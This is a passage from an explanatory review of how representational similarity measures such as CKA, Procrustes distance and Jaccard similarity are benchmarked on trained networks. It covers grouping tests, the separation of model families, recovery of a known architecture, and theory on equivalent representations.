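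| Both groups fail completely | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Every pair has the same score | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

With three groups, each group has 50 connecting pairs, so a measure that gives every pair the same score gets 10/60, or 0.17, instead of the 0.29 it gets with two groups. A score of 0.30 is therefore close to useless with two groups but somewhat better with three.

### The best measure depends on the domain

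The researchers ranked the measures on every combination of test, dataset and architecture. Overall, linear CKA came first in language, eighth in vision and eleventh on graphs. Jaccard similarity, which is closely related to neighbour overlap, came first in vision. Jaccard similarity is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct neighbours in the two lists combined. If two lists of ten share five inputs, their overlap is 0.5 and their Jaccard similarity is 5/15, or 0.33.

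Neighbour-based measures also did well on graphs. Procrustes distance ranked in the top half in every domain, which supports Ding and colleagues' view that it is a safe choice. RSA and SVCCA did not stand out.

The table shows results for one network and dataset per domain. GraphSAGE, the graph network, classified photos from Flickr. BERT classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and ResNet18 classified photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. The accuracy, output and layer rows give Spearman's rho, and the other rows give the score from the worked example.

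| Test | Domain | CKA | Procrustes | Jaccard | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | Graph | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| | Language | −0.06 | −0.14 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| | Vision | 0.36 | 0.21 | −0.11 | −0.02 |
| Output difference (probabilities) | Graph | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| | Language | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.54 | −0.32 |
| | Vision | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Random labels | Graph | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
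| | Language | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| | Vision | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Shortcuts | Graph | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| | Language | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| | Vision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Augmentation | Graph | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| | Language | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| | Vision | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Layer monotonicity | Graph | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
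| | Language | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| | Vision | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.11 |

CKA separated the shortcut groups perfectly for ResNet18 but scored only 0.38 for BERT. The low score is partly specific to BERT, since CKA scored 0.87 for SmolLM2 on the same film reviews. The SmolLM2 copies all started from the same pretrained weights and the BERT copies did not, so the BERT copies may have differed more within each group. But the ALBERT copies also shared their starting weights, and CKA scored only 0.58 for them.

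PWCCA put the layers of GraphSAGE and BERT in perfect order but scored 0.11 for ResNet18. The layers of convolutional networks differ in size, so the researchers had to shrink them to a common grid. For measures that need more inputs than units, they also had to treat positions in the image as extra inputs and then discard most of them. They call this resampling suboptimal, and it may partly explain the low ResNet18 score.

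An overall rank can also exaggerate small differences. On the ResNet18 shortcut test, twelve measures scored 1.00, so PWCCA, at 0.99, would rank 13th at best. The ranking gives equal weight to tests on which no measure does much better than chance.

### Outputs are easier to follow than accuracy

For image networks, the results of the accuracy test were close to chance. On the 100 ImageNet classes, the researchers report 164 correlations between similarity and accuracy difference, across all measures and seven architectures. Twelve are significant at the 5 per cent level, where chance would produce about eight. Four of the twelve are negative.

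Even these twelve may overstate the evidence, because the 45 pairs come from only ten networks, and one unusual network can affect a fifth of the pairs.

Output differences can reveal a relationship that accuracy misses. For the smaller vision transformer on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the same ten networks gave these correlations:

| Measure | Accuracy difference | Disagreement in predicted class | Difference in probabilities |
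|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | −0.17 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Procrustes distance | −0.12 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Jaccard similarity | −0.19 | 0.53 | 0.82 |

All three measures followed the probabilities closely without following accuracy at all.

But the strength of this relationship varies greatly. CKA's correlation with the difference in probabilities ranged from 0.13 to 0.89 across architectures on CIFAR-100, but only from −0.13 to 0.30 on the ImageNet classes. The larger vision transformer was an exception to the weak results on accuracy, with a correlation of 0.90 for CKA on CIFAR-100. A few poorly trained copies could produce this high correlation, because they would differ from the others in accuracy, outputs and representation.

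Jaccard similarity did best overall on output differences in vision. The study of adversarially robust networks described earlier gives some independent support. Klabunde and colleagues divided ImageNet images by whether two networks predicted the same class. Of their four measures, only Jaccard similarity gave slightly lower scores to the images on which the networks disagreed. A different prediction for an input may show up more clearly as a change in its ten nearest neighbours than as a change in the overall geometry.

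### A single number can detect random labels

Three of the 24 measures reduce each network to one number and compare the two numbers. Magnitude is the length of the average activation vector. Concentricity is the average cosine similarity between each input's activation vector and that average. Uniformity is how evenly the activation vectors are spread across directions. Shuffling the order of one network's inputs would not change any of these scores, so they don't measure whether two networks treat the same inputs alike.

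These measures still did very well on random labels. Concentricity scored 0.96 for BERT, compared with 0.59 for CKA. Uniformity scored 0.90 for GraphSAGE, compared with 0.66 for CKA, and magnitude separated the ResNet18 groups perfectly. Memorising random labels apparently changes the overall shape of the activations enough to identify the groups. A measure can therefore pass this test without detecting any correspondence between two networks' representations.

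The shortcut test is better in this respect. For ResNet18, the three single-number measures scored between 0.37 and 0.75, while CKA, Procrustes distance and Jaccard similarity all scored 1.00. Passing the test appears to require information about which images a network treats as similar. But the groups also differ in accuracy when the clues are random, so a measure that tracked only the networks' outputs could also pass.

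Failing the random-label test is also hard to interpret. Suppose there are three groups, and networks trained on more random labels resemble one another less, even within their own group. The correct-label group then scores 1. The middle group scores 0.17, because its members resemble the correct-label networks more than they resemble one another. The most random group scores 0.10. The average is 0.42 and the conformity rate is 0.50.

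Klabunde and colleagues report these two values for Procrustes distance on the smaller vision transformer with ImageNet images, and on ResNet18 with CIFAR-100. If this pattern is the cause, the measure may be right. The test requires networks that memorise arbitrary labels to resemble one another, but they need not memorise them in the same way, and in the graph experiments each network even received its own random labels.

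### Why scaling changes the ranking

The benchmark includes two versions of Procrustes distance. Both subtract each unit's mean, but only the standard version scales every representation to length 1.

Suppose the correct-label networks have representations of length 10 and the random-label networks have representations of length 20. After scaling, every pair has the same squared distance of 0.2, so the standard version can't separate the groups. Without scaling, the squared distance is

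length₁² + length₂² − 2 × 0.9 × length₁ × length₂

This gives 20 between two correct-label networks, 80 between two random-label networks and 140 between one of each. The two groups now separate perfectly, purely because of the size of the activations.

| Test and network | Scaled | Unscaled |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels, BERT | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Random labels, GraphSAGE | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Augmentation, ResNet18 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
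| Output difference, GraphSAGE | 0.63 | −0.18 |

Whether to scale the activations depends on whether their size matters for the comparison. Size helps when it differs consistently between groups. If it varies from seed to seed for reasons unrelated to the output, it only adds noise, which may be what happened with GraphSAGE's outputs.

A change to the final formula, by contrast, may have no effect on the results. For example, the benchmark includes both the scaled distance and an angular version of it. A larger angle always means a larger distance, so the two measures rank every set of pairs identically and get the same results.

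Other settings can matter as much as scaling. The researchers set the penalty in the GULP distance to 0, which makes it a form of CCA. GULP's results therefore resemble those of CCA-type measures and don't show how well it works with a nonzero penalty.

### What the benchmark leaves untested

The researchers chose the last hidden layer because it feeds directly into the classifier, so they can use the network's outputs to check that it learned the shortcut. The rankings may not apply to earlier layers. They also may not apply to networks that generate text or control a robot, because every network in the benchmark performs classification. The benchmark doesn't compare networks that take different types of input, so its rankings don't cover the comparisons between vision and language models discussed earlier.

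A deeper problem is that the researchers verified the groups by their behaviour. If five networks lose the same amount of accuracy when a dot becomes unreliable, they probably all rely on the dot, but they may detect and use it in different ways. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that networks with identical behaviour can work differently inside, which could distort the scores. A measure that picked up such a difference within a group would score lower on the benchmark.

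The rankings are most useful for questions that resemble one of the tests. The results suggest that CKA, Procrustes distance and Jaccard similarity are better choices than SVCCA for finding out whether image networks rely on different visual features. SVCCA scored 0.55 on the ResNet18 shortcut test. For output differences, the researchers recommend Jaccard similarity in vision, RSA on graphs and distance correlation in language. Distance correlation works like CKA but uses the distances between inputs instead of their inner products.

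### Comparing whole networks

Researchers can use the benchmark's networks and scores to compare later measures directly with those already tested. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) introduces measures that combine several layers of each network before comparing the two. These measures use diffusion geometry, which describes a dataset through random walks between its points.

The calculation starts from a layer's centred table K of similarities between n inputs:

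P = 1/n + αK, with α small enough that no entry is negative

Each row of P sums to 1, so its entries can serve as the probabilities of moving from one input to another, with moves between similar inputs more likely. Multiplying the tables of several layers gives the probabilities for a walk that takes one step in each layer. The whole-network version of CKA compares these products between two networks.

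The random walk is mainly a way of interpreting the calculation. Since every row and column of K sums to zero, the product for two layers is

P₂P₁ = 1/n + α₂α₁K₂K₁

CKA's centring removes the 1/n, and its normalisation removes the α's, so the new measure is equivalent to CKA between products of ordinary similarity tables. It gives the most weight to structure that is strong in all the chosen layers.

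A simpler "multi-scale" version multiplies one layer's table by itself. When two networks share singular vectors, this turns the fourth powers in the CKA formula into eighth powers, so the strongest directions dominate even more. The reported score weights this version by one third and the ordinary measure by two thirds.

The table compares the correlations of the whole-network measures with the highest correlation among the original 24 measures in each case. SST2 is the set of film reviews, and MNLI is the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

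| Dataset | Target | Network | Best of the 24 | Whole-network CKA | Whole-network distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | Accuracy | BERT | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| SST2 | Accuracy | SmolLM2 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| SST2 | Probabilities | BERT | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| SST2 | Probabilities | SmolLM2 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| MNLI | Accuracy | BERT | 0.32 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| MNLI | Accuracy | SmolLM2 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
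| MNLI | Probabilities | BERT | 0.47 | −0.02 | 0.03 |
| MNLI | Probabilities | SmolLM2 | 0.66 | −0.31 | −0.34 |

On SST2, the new measures beat the best of the 24 original measures in several cases. These gains disappeared on MNLI, even with the same choice of layers, and results on graphs were mixed. On the ImageNet classes, whole-network distance correlation followed accuracy differences more closely than any of the original measures for the two VGG networks (0.32 and 0.19), but no whole-network measure did so for the ResNets.

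The choice of layers may also have raised the best scores. For BERT, the researchers used five layers spread across the network in the accuracy test but only the last two in the output-difference test, and they report that which selection worked best depended on the test. With only ten networks per test, trying several selections could produce a high correlation by chance.

On the BERT shortcut test, the original 24 measures scored at most 0.64, while every measure that *From Layers to Networks* added scored at least 0.96. A difference in how the researchers ran the test seems a more likely explanation than such a large advantage for every added measure. Multi-scale CKA scored 1.00 and ordinary linear CKA scored 0.38, even though linear CKA makes up two thirds of the multi-scale score and the two had similar results on BERT's other tests. CKA with a Gaussian kernel, which is not a new measure,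 also scored 1.00.

The strongest evidence for combining layers comes from Ding and colleagues' hardest language tests, where the researchers used all eight layers of the smaller BERT models and so didn't have to choose among them. Whole-network CKA raised the best rank correlation from 0.24 to 0.41 on antonyms and from 0.12 to 0.20 on numerical reasoning. The 0.24 and 0.12 figures are averages of correlations computed separately at each layer, so some of the gain may come from pooling information across layers. Averaging ordinary CKA scores over the same eight layers before computing the correlation would show how much the multiplication adds.

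## Can a score tell kinds of model apart and pick out the right one?

Klabunde and colleagues had to train networks specially for ReSi's groups. Published models provide ground truth with less work, because their architecture and training method are already on record. A separation test checks whether a measure gives higher scores to models of the same family than to models of different families. A recovery test generates data from one known model and checks whether the score ranks that model first among several candidates.

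### Three ways to measure separation

Suppose family A has three models, and the similarities between them are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Family B also has three, with similarities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Each model's similarities to the three models of the other family are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Researchers use three statistics to describe how well such scores separate the families:

- **d-prime** divides the gap between the average scores by their typical spread: d′ = (mean within − mean between) / √(½ × (variance within + variance between)).
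- **Silhouette** compares a model's average distance to its own family, a, with its average distance to the other family, b. It is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two, averaged over models, and ranges from −1 to 1.
- **ROC-AUC** is the chance that a random within-family pair scores higher than a random between-family pair, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5.

For family A, the average scores are 0.8 within and 0.5 between, and the typical spread is 0.082, so d′ is 0.3/0.082. Taking distance as 1 minus similarity gives these results:

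| | d′ | Silhouette | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 3.67 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Family B | 0 | 0.00 | 0.5 |
| Average | 1.84 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

Family B's members resemble one another no more than they resemble family A, so family B is not a distinguishable group, although this can't be seen from the averages.

### Six families of image model

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, tested 35 models trained on ImageNet-1k. Eighteen were convolutional networks, 14 trained on labelled images (supervised) and four trained without labels (self-supervised). Nine were vision transformers, four supervised and five self-supervised. The other eight came from two hybrid designs, ConvNeXt and Swin, which the researchers treated as separate families. They compared the models at the layer before the output.

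The table's rows for CKA and two forms of CCA come from a follow-up, *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026). The other rows come from the original study.

| Measure | d′ | Silhouette | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 | 0.56 | 0.926 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 | – | – |
| Soft matching | 3.59 | 0.29 | 0.899 |
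| Procrustes | 3.03 | 0.21 | 0.898 |
| Linear prediction | 2.02 | 0.13 | 0.814 |
| PWCCA | 1.55 | – | – |
| SVCCA | 1.02 | – | – |

Soft matching pairs individual units of one network with units of the other, splitting a unit between several partners if the networks differ in width. Procrustes allows any rotation or reflection, and linear prediction allows any linear map. Wu and colleagues conclude that the scores separate model families less well as the permitted map becomes more flexible, because a flexible map can remove the differences between them.

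Flexibility can't fully explain the differences, since linear CKA ignores rotations just as Procrustes does but separates the families better than Procrustes. The extra weight CKA gives to strong directions may also help. The advantage of soft matching over Procrustes is uncertain because their ROC-AUC values are almost identical. Also, a family of four models has only six within-family pairs, which is few for estimating the variance that d′ depends on.

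### Fusing several measures

The follow-up also combined the measures using Similarity Network Fusion, a method from genomics:

1. For each measure, convert the scores into links between models, with the strength of a link falling steeply as distance grows.
2. Make a second version of each network of links that keeps only each model's five nearest neighbours.
3. Repeatedly update each measure's links by passing the average of the other measures' links through its own nearest-neighbour links.
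4. Average the updated networks.

Fusion strengthens links that several measures support and tends to remove weak links that appear in only one. The fused score reached a d′ of 12.42, about three times that of the best single measure. Averaging the measures did not help.

Wu and colleagues then applied fusion to brain scans of four people who had viewed the same 1,000 photographs. They tested whether each visual region resembled the same region in other people more than different regions. Fusion reached a d′ of 21.45, nearly five times that of the best single measure.

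Some of this gain may come from how fusion rescales the scores. Suppose a transformation squeezes family A's within-family scores into the range 0.88 to 0.90 and the between-family scores into 0.10 to 0.12, keeping them evenly spaced and in the same order. Family A's d′ would rise from 3.7 to about 96. ROC-AUC would stay the same because it depends only on the order of the scores, but the follow-up judged fusion by d′, silhouette and a ratio of average similarities, which can all change even when the order doesn't. Applying the same steep conversion to a single measure would show how much of the gain comes from combining different measures.

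### Do the families behave differently?

In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) argue that a similarity measure should prioritise differences that affect behaviour. They compared 19 image models, some with random weights, on 20 sets of images. To measure behaviour, they trained a linear probe on each model's activations and compared the probes' answers, using statistics such as κ and the patterns of confusion between classes.

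Different measures were best at separating different kinds of model. Procrustes distinguished trained from untrained models with an average d′ of 3.73, compared with 0.57 for CCA and 0.55 for linear prediction. Soft matching was best at separating convolutional networks from transformers, with a d′ of 1.61. Layer width did not explain this, since sampling 768 units from every model gave nearly the same similarities.

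The behavioural measures separated trained from untrained models well but barely separated the architectures. Even the weakest measure had a d′ of 1.68 for training, while the best had a d′ of only 0.61 for architecture. The transformers were more accurate than the convolutional networks, but their error patterns were not very different.

Bo and colleagues then correlated each measure's similarity scores between models with the models' behavioural similarities. The average correlation was 0.70 for Procrustes, 0.66 for linear CKA, 0.53 for RSA, 0.30 for linear prediction and 0.22 for CCA. RSA, which best separated the six families, ranked only third here. Linear prediction may do badly because it is too flexible, since it gave high scores even when trained networks were used to predict the activations of untrained ones.

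Including untrained models makes these correlations hard to interpret. A measure could correlate strongly with behaviour just by separating trained from untrained models, even if it gave every pair of trained models the same score. Procrustes, CKA and RSA were also the three measures that were best at this separation. Repeating the correlation with only trained models would test whether these measures also track finer differences in behaviour.

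Bo and colleagues note that their results also depend on the linear probe, and that another way of reading the activations might favour other measures.

### Is origin the right standard?

A measure can detect a model's architecture or training method from traces that don't matter for function. For example, the last-layer activations of a ResNet are averages of values that can't be negative, whereas a vision transformer's can have either sign. Counting negative activations would separate these two families perfectly without comparing how the models treat any image.

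It is also unclear which facts about a model's origin should matter most. *The Triangle of Similarity* reports that architecture was the main predictor of both CKA and Procrustes similarity among image models, even on images unlike their training data. But *MOSAIC* (2026), which studied models for analysing tissue images, found that similarity followed training objective more consistently than architecture. Virchow and Virchow2 were its only pair of models with exactly the same architecture, but geometry-sensitive measures scored them as less alike than models with different architectures.

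Wu and colleagues' fused scores also grouped self-supervised ResNets more closely with self-supervised transformers than with supervised ResNets. These studies used different models, so their findings may all be correct. But a benchmark that required high similarity within each architecture would penalise a measure for accurately capturing the pattern in the tissue models.

A measure that gives two families a high similarity score may therefore be right. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their test relies on human intuition about which models belong together, and that different families sometimes converge. Testing whether a measure separates families is useful if a researcher wants to detect architecture or training method. But success on this test is weak evidence that the measure tracks function, and the small behavioural differences between architectures suggest that separating families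 and tracking function can conflict.

### Recovering a known architecture

A recovery test assumes only that the right candidate should rank first, so it doesn't require an assumption about how alike two families of models should be. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) used one to examine comparisons between artificial networks and brains. On Brain-Score, networks with very different architectures predicted recordings from three of four visual areas about equally well. Either the networks were equally good models of the brain, or the method couldn't tell them apart.

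To find out, the researchers replaced the brain with an artificial network. They used six architectures, including convolutional networks, a transformer and CORnet-S, whose recurrent connections feed activity back. Each served as the target in turn, and the candidates included a copy of it trained from another seed, except for one architecture whose copy had identical weights. They sampled 3,000 units from each target layer to imitate the limited number of neurons that scientists can record.

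Linear CKA ranked the correct architecture first for every target tested, although some wrong candidates scored nearly as high. Linear regression usually ranked the correct architecture first too, but it ranked a wrong one first for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. For some layers of ResNet18, it ranked CORnet-S first. If ResNet18 had been a brain, a researcher might have concluded from this that it had recurrent connections, as CORnet-S does.

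The researchers measured the margin of success with an identifiability index:

index = (score of correct model − average score of wrong models) / (score of correct model + average score of wrong models)

If the correct model scores 0.9 and the others score 0.6, the index is (0.9 − 0.6)/(0.9 + 0.6), or 0.2. The index rose with depth, and it was higher for photographs and synthetic objects than for textures and noise. The set of textures and noise had only 135 images, while the others had at least 3,000, so its small size may also have contributed to the lower index.

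In a harder version, Han and colleagues left out the target's exact architecture and tested whether the scores could still identify its general type. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers with three targets. The table shows the number of target layers for which the two types' scores did not differ significantly.

| Target | CKA | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|
| VGG13 (convolutional) | 1 | 3 |
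| ResNet34 (convolutional) | 7 | 6 |
| ViT-L/16 (transformer) | 7 | 1 |

CKA identified the right model every time when the exact architecture was among the candidates, but not when it had to identify only the general type. On that second test, regression had fewer inconclusive layers overall. The second test is closer to real research, because no artificial candidate has exactly the architecture of a brain. The size of a score is also a poor guide to whether a candidate is right. AlexNet predicted brain recordings about as well as it predicted another copy of AlexNet, so a wrong model can score as highly as a correct one would.

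### When the wrong model fits best

The networks in these tests produced exact activations, but real measurements are noisy. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, simulated a noisy experiment based on human similarity judgements. In the original task, people saw photographs of three objects and chose the odd one out. A vision model can predict the choice from the similarities S between its representations of the three images:

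probability that a is the odd one out = exp(S_bc/T) / (exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T))

The more alike b and c are, the more likely the model is to choose a. T controls how random the choices are. If T = 1 and the similarities are S_bc = 2, S_ab = 1 and S_ac = 0, the probabilities are 67 per cent for a, 24 per cent for c and 9 per cent for b.

Researchers often improve the predictions by applying a trained linear map W to the model's activations before computing the similarities. For a layer with 1,024 units, W has about a million adjustable weights. Avitan and Golan tested whether this fitting still identifies the right model:

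1. Fit a map for each of 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgements.
2. Choose one fitted model and use it to generate artificial choices, with T set so that the choices are as variable as people's.
3. Fit new maps for all 20 models, including the one that generated the data, to these choices.
4. Test the predictions on new images, and count a success if the generating model predicts best.

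They repeated this 600 times for each amount of data, using every model as the generator 30 times. Guessing would succeed 5 per cent of the time. With thousands of artificial choices for training, the right model came out best less than 20 per cent of the time. The rate was still below 50 per cent at about 100,000 choices and below 80 per cent at 4.2 million. When they added ten more models, the rate levelled off near 70 per cent.

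Broader categories were not much easier to recover. With 4.2 million choices and 30 models, the winner had the correct type of training objective (out of three) 73.7 per cent of the time and the correct type of architecture (out of two) 70.3 per cent of the time.

The errors were systematic. One model, a ResNet-50 trained by OpenAI on images paired with text, often scored highest when another model had generated the data. Differences in the number of adjustable weights did not explain these errors, since reducing every model to 500 principal components did not improve recovery.

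The fitting appears to be a major cause. It moved all the models towards a human-like arrangement of the images, which made them more alike. The OpenAI model was already close to that arrangement and changed little. Models that changed a lot were harder to recover from their own data. In step 3, such a model has to relearn a large change from noisy choices, while a penalty in the fitting procedure pulls it back towards its original representation. Another model that started closer to the target can therefore be selected instead. Models whose fitted representations had more effective dimensions were also harder to recover.

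### The price of a better fit

Less flexible fitting makes the right model easier to identify, but the fitted models predict human choices less accurately. The table summarises the published accuracies for the 20 models on the human data. Guessing gives 33 per cent, and predicting each person's choice from the majority choice of the other people gives 67.8 per cent.

| Fitting allowed | Average | Worst model | Best model |
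|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2% | 36.9% | 53.7% |
| One weight per unit | 49.4% | 39.9% | 55.8% |
| Linear map to 30 dimensions | 55.7% | 51.2% | 59.4% |
| Full linear map | 55.5% | 50.7% | 59.6% |

A full linear map raises average accuracy by 12 points but roughly halves the gap between the best and worst models. A supervised vision transformer leads the OpenAI model by 5.9 points without fitting but trails it by 0.3 points with a full map. Fitting the map therefore removes much of the evidence that could distinguish the models. This is a problem for a researcher who wants to know which model represents objects as people do, but not for one who only wants to predict human choices.

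The recovery rates depend on the 20 models and this task, and might differ for brain recordings. Avitan and Golan recommend running a recovery simulation before comparing models, restricting the map, and choosing images on which the models disagree. Even perfect recovery in a simulation would not guarantee a correct answer about people, because none of the candidates is a human brain.

Testing on new kinds of stimuli can also expose a model that fits well for the wrong reasons. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) modeled a simulated zebrafish with a known neural circuit. An automated search found models that predicted activity very accurately on familiar kinds of stimuli but failed on new kinds, because they relied on statistical shortcuts. Adding information about the circuit's structure to the search helped it recover the mechanism.

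## Can networks compute the same function with different representations?

A similarity score can indicate what a network computes only if the computation restricts the representation. Braun and colleagues worked out how strongly it does so in two-layer linear networks, which are simple enough for exact proofs. They start from the change of coordinates described earlier, in which replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activations but not the output.

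### An example with two hidden units

One example is a network that copies two numbers from its input to its output. In the original version, each hidden unit passes on one number. The altered version uses the matrix Q with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), whose inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2).

| | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of W₁ | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (2, 1), (1, 1) |
| Rows of W₂ | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, −1), (−1, 2) |
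| Hidden activations for input (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Hidden activations for input (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Output for input (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Output for input (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Cosine similarity of the two hidden vectors | 0 | 0.95 |
| Sum of squared weights | 4 | 14 |

The outputs match for every other input too, because any input is a weighted sum of these two. But the table of inner products between hidden vectors, which CKA starts from, has changed from rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) to rows (5, 3) and (3, 2). The hidden vectors for the two inputs were at right angles and now point in almost the same direction.

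Adding the inputs (−1, 0) and (0, −1), so that the activations average zero, gives a linear CKA of 0.72 between the two networks, while CCA is still 1. With only two hidden directions, CKA can't fall much further. If the original representation has d equally strong directions, a suitable Q can bring CKA close to 1/√d, or 0.1 when d = 100.

### Four classes of solution

The similarity table stays the same when Q is a rotation or reflection, so the question is which solutions differ by more than a rotation or reflection. Braun and colleagues divide the networks that reach the lowest possible training error into four classes, according to what else they minimise. H stands for the hidden activations on the training inputs.

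| Class | Also minimises | Possible similarity tables |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost any |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖², the size of the overall map | Almost any |
| Minimum representation-norm | ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖² | One, fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | One, fixed by the training data |

Besides the freedom to choose Q, the hidden layers of general and least-squares solutions can also carry input directions that are irrelevant to the task, as long as the second layer cancels them.

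Suppose a network with one hidden unit must multiply a number by 9. Weights of 9 and 1 do this, with a sum of squares of 82, and so do weights of 3 and 3, with a sum of 18. The sum is smallest only when the two weights are equal in size, so requiring the minimum norm fixes the strength of the hidden signal. With more hidden units, the same argument fixes the strength of every direction, and the representation can differ only by rotations and reflections.

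Braun and colleagues illustrated this with 16 items in a hierarchy, in which a pea, for example, is alive, a plant and a vegetable. The inputs were random vectors, and the network had to output each item's place in the hierarchy. In one solution without a minimum-norm constraint, they arranged the hidden activations into a picture of an elephant. The network still solved the task, but its similarity table did not show which items were related. In the minimum representation-norm solution, items closer together in the hierarchy had more similar representations. In the minimum weight-norm solution, the table reflected both the hierarchy and chance similarities between the input vectors.

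### Scores among equivalent networks

To see how this affects common measures, the researchers moved networks at random among solutions of the same class. The networks had six inputs, 16 hidden units and two outputs, and learned four training examples. The researchers compared networks that computed the same function, and also networks that computed different functions.

Linear regression from one hidden layer to another gave slightly higher scores on average when the two networks computed the same function, but the class of solution mattered more. Least-squares solutions predicted other representations well, even those of networks that computed a different function. The lowest scores came from using a minimum-norm solution to predict a least-squares one, although both might compute the same function.

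The small task probably exaggerates this. A minimum-norm layer in this task uses only two dimensions, while a least-squares layer can use four. Four independent dimensions are enough to reproduce any target on four examples, so some of the high scores were almost inevitable. Braun and colleagues present the simulations as illustrations and leave a systematic study to later work.

RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably whenever a comparison included a least-squares solution, whether or not the functions matched. Scores between minimum-norm solutions stayed constant, but the two minimum-norm classes did not match perfectly even when they computed the same function, because each class has its own similarity table.

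### Reshaping a trained network

Nonlinear networks have similar freedom to change their representations without changing their function, though nobody has fully described it. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They then adjusted the weights until the activations for 1,024 training images, plotted together, looked like a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class as before.

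That requirement is looser than keeping the function, because class probabilities and answers to new images could still change. The researchers therefore also tried changes that keep the outputs exactly the same:

- multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number;
- duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies;
- adding units with random incoming weights and no effect on the output.

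They also changed the weights for input directions that never occur in the training data, which leaves the outputs on that data unchanged. These changes were enough to produce a similarity table that no longer reflected the digits.

### Which pressures tie a representation to its task?

Many representations can compute the same function, but only some pressures can favour the orderly ones. The two-unit example shows why, for pressures such as the need to perform well on new data or to be robust to noise. The errors below are squared errors averaged over the two inputs, and the noise has a variance of 0.01 for each input value or weight.

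| Source of error | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs | 0 | 0 |
| Noise in the inputs | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Noise in the weights | 0.04 | 0.14 |

Test error and sensitivity to input noise depend only on the product W₂W₁, which is the same in both networks. Input noise favours least-squares solutions, since a network shouldn't respond to directions that carry only noise, but this restricts the product and not how it is factored into W₁ and W₂.

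With noise in the weights, by contrast, large second-layer weights amplify errors in the first layer, and large hidden activations amplify errors in the second. Braun and colleagues prove that, for suitably scaled noise, only minimum representation-norm solutions minimize expected error.

Tests on eight ReLU networks broadly agreed. Rescaled units and units with no effect on the output made the networks more sensitive to weight noise but did not raise their test error. Duplicated units did less harm, because the noise in the two copies partly averages out.

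### Does ordinary training remove the freedom?

The proofs cover every possible solution, but training reaches some solutions more often than others, so real networks may differ much less than the theory allows. Braun and colleagues suggest that a bias toward low-norm solutions could explain why separately trained networks often have similar representations.

For a two-layer linear network, there is a simple argument for this reply. Gradient descent with very small steps never changes the matrix

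W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂

If the weights start close to zero, this difference starts near zero and stays there, so the two layers end up contributing almost equally, as in the minimum weight-norm solution. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks the difference during training. With larger starting weights and no penalty, each copy keeps its own difference, and the copies generally end up with different similarity tables. *From Plato to Aristotle* includes a related proof that the training procedure determines whether distances agree across runs of linear autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce their input.

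Randomness in training can have a similar effect. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) studies deep linear networks placed between fixed layers. Almost all solutions with the lowest training error are unaligned. But stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small batch of examples, behaves approximately as if it also penalised large gradients. Ziyin and Chuang prove that when two networks minimise this penalty, every layer of both has the same similarity table, up to scale. This holds even if the networks differ in width and depth and receive different invertible transformations of the inputs.

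In the two-unit example, if the errors in the labels are equally large for both outputs, the gradient penalty is proportional to the sum of squared weights, which is 14 for the altered network and 4 for the original. But Ziyin and Chuang note that weight decay and the gradient penalty often push the weights in different directions. The alignment also breaks down if the network's remaining errors depend on the input, as they would for a linear network that can't fit its task.

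Experiments partly support the reply. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) reports that two six-layer networks, trained separately on randomly transformed MNIST images, became aligned across every pair of layers, whether their units were linear or nonlinear. The convolutional networks in the layer-matching test were less uniform, since CKA could tell their layers apart. But CKA matched layers across seeds more than 99 per cent of the time, which would be very unlikely if each new seed produced an arbitrary similarity table.

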